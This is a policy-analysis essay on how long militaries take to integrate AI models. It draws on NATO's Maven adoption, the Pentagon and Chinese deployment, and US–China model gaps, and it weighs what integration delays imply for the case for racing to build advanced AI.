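The Maduro raid came 22 months after March 2024. American analysts may have used models for unreported work before then, but Israel probably moved faster. It was at war, it had worked closely with Microsoft for decades, and it bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft, so it needed no agreement with OpenAI. By July 2024 it was keeping more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers. The United States did not approve OpenAI's models for top-secret work until January 2025, when it cleared them for use in a cloud cut off from the internet. Isolating the models in this way caused part of the American delay.

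### NATO: six months to buy, fifteen more to finish

NATO bought its own version of Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining what it needed. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the announcement from NATO's communications agency (NCIA), calls this one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history and says its operational headquarters was expected to start using the software within 30 days.

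Staff tried Maven in an exercise that May, but the head of the Maven task force said that a larger exercise later in 2025 would be the "first real test" (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). NATO's Norfolk command was not due to start integrating it until April or May 2026 (Janes, 2026). The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, 454 days after the purchase (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). It also received full security accreditation for NATO's classified network that month, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. The task force's director later told SIGNAL Media that Maven had more than 10,000 users.

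NATO's adoption of Maven is a useful test because Palantir had already developed the software and American commands already relied on it. The 454 days went mostly to connecting NATO's data, building applications, testing, and installing the system at one headquarters after another. NATO was slower partly because each country can restrict how others use the intelligence it shares. For example, a task force officer says that if a country marks a commercial image as not for targeting, Maven must keep it out of the targeting process.

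NATO's Maven works with models from Meta and the French company Mistral, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The versions are not public, so NATO's access lag for any particular model is unknown. The 454 days measure how long a large military organization took to adopt a finished product. The Pentagon could get a new model in less time and still take that long to adopt new software.

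*Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland has signed its own contract for Maven. This gives only a contract date, so the lag to military use can't be calculated yet.

### The comparisons side by side

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Closest American measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated models on GenAI.mil | Public release | Staff can log in | 0 to about 180 days | Access lag |
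| US businesses | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | About a fifth of firms use any AI, spring 2026 | About three and a half years | None, because it is a share of firms |
| Navy radio | Could have started, 1899 | Full integration | 15 years | Reorganization |
| Fire Scout | First flight, 2013 | Cleared for operations, 2019 | About 6 years | Accreditation |
| Project Maven, first use | Algorithm training | Live operations | Under a year | First mission use |
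| Project Maven, wide use | Launch, April 2017 | Heavy use by combatant commands, by April 2025 | At most 8 years | Broad adoption |
| DeepSeek in China, demand | R1's release, 20 January 2025 | First procurement document, February 2025 | 12 to 39 days | None, because it comes before a contract |
| DeepSeek in China, use | R1's release, if that was the model | Reported use in hospitals, by 23 March 2025 | At most 62 days | First login at a few sites |
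| Israel | Hamas attack, 7 October 2023 | Use nearly 200 times higher, March 2024 | About 5 months | None, because it is growth in use |
| NATO Maven, purchase | Requirement outlined | Purchase, 25 March 2025 | 6 months | Contract |
| NATO Maven, service | Purchase, 25 March 2025 | Full operational capability, 22 June 2026 | 454 days | Broad access to new software |

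## What do the delays imply for the case for racing to build advanced AI?

NATO needed 454 days to bring a finished software product into full service. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. If the American military is as slow as NATO to benefit from a new model, China will have an equally good model before American forces gain much from theirs. This is an objection to racing, meaning building the most advanced AI as fast as possible so that China does not get there first. But China's military also has to integrate its models, which weakens the objection.

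### A lead that expires

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes several advocates of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give "a decisive military advantage". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.

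Katzke and Futerman reply that the advantage would have to come suddenly. If AI strengthens armies gradually, other states can develop and spread it themselves and stay roughly level. They cite Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity to support this. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) similarly argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, any race is mostly a race to adopt it across many industries.

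A military could also lose its advantage after adopting AI. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points to Ukraine, where both sides responded to drones with jammers and nets. Enemies will target any system that gives the other side a large advantage, so an army that relies on AGI would have to keep replacing the systems it loses, and factory output would limit its gains.

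Captain Kyle Dotterrer, who writes for the Modern War Institute, agrees that leads are short because new techniques spread within weeks or months through papers and published models. He argues that the race will therefore go to the nation that "fields them fastest". In his view, slow integration is a reason to integrate faster and has little bearing on how fast the labs should go.

### How long an advantage lasts

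Start counting on the day one country releases a model. Its own forces benefit once they have integrated it. The rival's forces benefit after the rival has matched the model and integrated its version. The window is the time between those two dates:

- Window = rival's delay in models + rival's integration delay − own integration delay

Suppose a rival is 7 months behind in models and takes 12 months to integrate one, while the leader takes 3. The leader's forces start to benefit 3 months after the leader builds its model and the rival's after 19, so only the leader benefits for 7 + 12 − 3 = 16 months. If both militaries take 60 months to integrate a model, the leader benefits alone for 7 months, starting five years after it builds the model.

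| Invented case | Rival's model delay | Rival's integration | Own integration | Leader benefits | Rival benefits | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader integrates faster | 7 | 12 | 3 | Month 3 | Month 19 | 16 months |
| Both slow | 7 | 60 | 60 | Month 60 | Month 67 | 7 months |
| Both fast | 7 | 1 | 1 | Month 1 | Month 8 | 7 months |
| Rival integrates faster | 7 | 3 | 12 | Month 12 | Month 10 | −2 months |

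If all militaries take equally long to adopt new AI models, the leading country's military advantage comes later but lasts just as long. Showing that all militaries are slow is therefore not enough to show that the advantage disappears. If China leads, its advantage would also start five years late and last as long as it would have without the delay.

Delays still matter, because an advantage that arrives in 2031 can't help in a war in 2028, and a five-year delay gives the rival time to steal the model, prepare defenses or negotiate. But a delay removes the advantage only if newer models overtake the one the race was about, or if the rival integrates AI faster.

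In the last row of the table, the country that builds the model first is second to put it into military use. This happens whenever its military's extra delay, compared with the rival's, is longer than its lead in building models. Saving a month on integration brings military use forward by exactly as much as building the model a month earlier.

### Old models that never get used

Under the formula, a military repeats integration for every model. If each model needs its own 60 months of integration, both the leader's and the rival's forces will always be using five-year-old AI, and a 7-month lead today will become a 7-month lead on the battlefield in five years.

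Suppose instead that most of the work happens once. Both militaries spend 60 months connecting data, training people and rewriting procedures, and after that either can install a new model in one month. When the leader finishes in month 60, it will install the newest model it has then, rather than the one from month 0. Its lead in month 0 will matter only if it lasts. A country that fell behind in month 20 and caught up by month 55 would lose nothing on the battlefield.

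This is the strongest version of the case against racing now. The American record gives it some support, because the longest waits came before a company's first approval, and GPT-4o had overtaken GPT-4 by the time that approval came.

The argument holds only if the lead in month 60 has little to do with the lead in month 0. Many advocates of racing expect the opposite, because they think AI will soon do much of the work of building its successors, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, replies that nobody knows what conditions this feedback between AI and AI development needs or where it stops. If it works as advocates expect, the early lead is the one that matters, however long the military takes to adopt new models.

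### How far ahead are American models?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. On that index, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The best evidence for 2026 is a May evaluation by the Commerce Department's testing institute, CAISI (2026). It found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. Some of the tests are also not public, so developers are less likely to have trained on them.

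CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another Chinese model, released on 16 June, with older American ones. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December. In cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

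| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, in Import AI | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |

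How Chinese models compare with American ones also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in one ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. An army would care more about the cyberattack results than the front-end coding ranking.

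Percentage gaps can't be used in the formula because they measure differences in scores, and a small difference in scores can mean a lag of a few weeks or a year. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives about 3 percent. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 was 1.4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of high school mathematics problems that nearly every top model solves, but 19 points behind on a test of writing software exploits.

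Estimates in months depend on which models we compare, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose American models scored 148 in January and 153 in June, and a Chinese model scores 150 in August. The Chinese lag is 7 months if we measure from the January model and 2 months if we measure from the June model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's releases. CAISI also fits such a line, and in May it put the usual American lead at roughly 8 months.

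A gap of 7 or 8 months is therefore a reasonable estimate for overall ability, with a shorter one for cyber. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap might widen to 9 months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. But the estimates so far do not suggest that being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead.

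None of these figures measures how much of the American lead would vanish without racing, because both countries' labs were working at full speed when the testers measured the gap. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and note that some Chinese progress comes from American sources such as distillation and smuggled chips. If American labs stopped for six months and Chinese labs kept up their pace, a 7-month lead would shrink to 1 month. If half of Chinese progress depended on new American models, the lead would shrink to about 4 months.

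### Logins or results

The integration delay in the formula should run until the military benefits from the model, not just until staff can log in. That is hard to measure because most benefits, unlike logins, have no clear date.

The American position looks good when delays are measured to first login. Models took from zero to about six months to reach GenAI.mil, and some Chinese military hospitals were reportedly using a new DeepSeek model within about two. With a model gap of 7 months, the window is 7 + 2 − 0 = 9 months for a model that arrives as fast as Gemini 3.5 Flash did, and 7 + 2 − 6 = 3 months for one that takes as long as the model in ChatGPT Mil probably did. The Pentagon's delay can therefore cancel most of the American lead in models.

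Counting the delay until a military gets real benefit from a model could change the answer completely. These delays are longer, and the difference between two long delays can easily exceed the 7-month gap between American and Chinese models. Project Maven took up to eight years to reach wide use. Suppose the American military needs 36 months to get much out of a model. If China's needs 48, the American military benefits 19 months before China's does. If China's needs 24, China's military benefits 5 months earlier, despite having the later model. Nobody has measured either country's delay, so better estimates of the gap between models would do little to show which military would benefit first, or by how long.

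There are arguments for expecting China to be faster. Dotterrer cites Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who sees China's progress in military AI as a contest over adoption, which China's policy of moving civilian technology into military use is meant to win. But there is little evidence of Chinese adoption, and some of it suggests slow purchasing.

Mixing the two measures can easily inflate the window. If we count one month for Americans to log in and 48 months for the Chinese military to reorganize, the formula gives 7 + 48 − 1 = 54 months. Both inputs might be accurate, but the result would be meaningless because the two sides would not have reached the same stage.

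The length of a window also doesn't measure how much the advantage matters. If two armies have equally good models, the one with more chips may be stronger because it can run more copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year but argued that America's lead in total computing power mattered more. The testers' results suggest that the prediction was too early. But if the paper is right about computing power, an American advantage could outlast the window. Dotterrer is less confident that this lead will help soldiers, because ships, aircraft and forward bases often can't connect to data centers in the United States.

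### An AI that does its own integrating

One reply to the slow-integration argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would shorten the delay, since it could connect databases, rewrite old software and draft the paperwork for security approval. Suppose people would need 60 months to integrate a model, and an advanced model cuts that to 6 for whoever has it. The leader finishes in month 6. The rival matches the model in month 7 and finishes in month 13. The leader is still the only one with an integrated model for 7 months, but that period starts four and a half years earlier.

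This reply restores the urgency of racing but doesn't increase the benefit of winning. It also applies only to delays caused by work that an AI could do. An AI can't make Congress pay for chips, and commanders may not trust AI software any sooner because it can handle its own installation.

The more ambitious reply is that 7 months would be enough. The formula assumes that the rival eventually catches up, but a leader with a decisive advantage could prevent that and keep the window open permanently. The reply therefore depends on whether the leader can win before the window would otherwise close.

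There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive against a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to far outperform people at cyberattack, but notes that it would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems. Mateusz adds that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite a far greater advantage than it has over China.

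These arguments are weaker if the AI is a true superintelligence, because they are based on what past weapons and armies could do. An AI that compressed decades of weapons research into a few months might find a way past decoys that no human planner has thought of. Factories would still have to build the new weapons, but 7 months might be enough to make a small number of very effective ones. I don't think anyone can rule this out, and slow integration by ordinary staff would matter least in this case.

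Racing toward that outcome has its own risks. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that expected to face a decisive disadvantage would have reason to attack data centers before the leader finished. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, points out that the rival's belief is enough, even if it is wrong. Slow integration makes this worse, since the rival would have five years to fear a model that takes that long to become useful. Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty, while Miles Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

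Katzke and Futerman also argue that AI could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which is when the risk of losing control of it is highest. Anyone who answers the slow-integration argument by predicting a sudden leap therefore has to accept a higher risk of losing control. If progress is gradual, that risk is smaller, but rivals have time to catch up.
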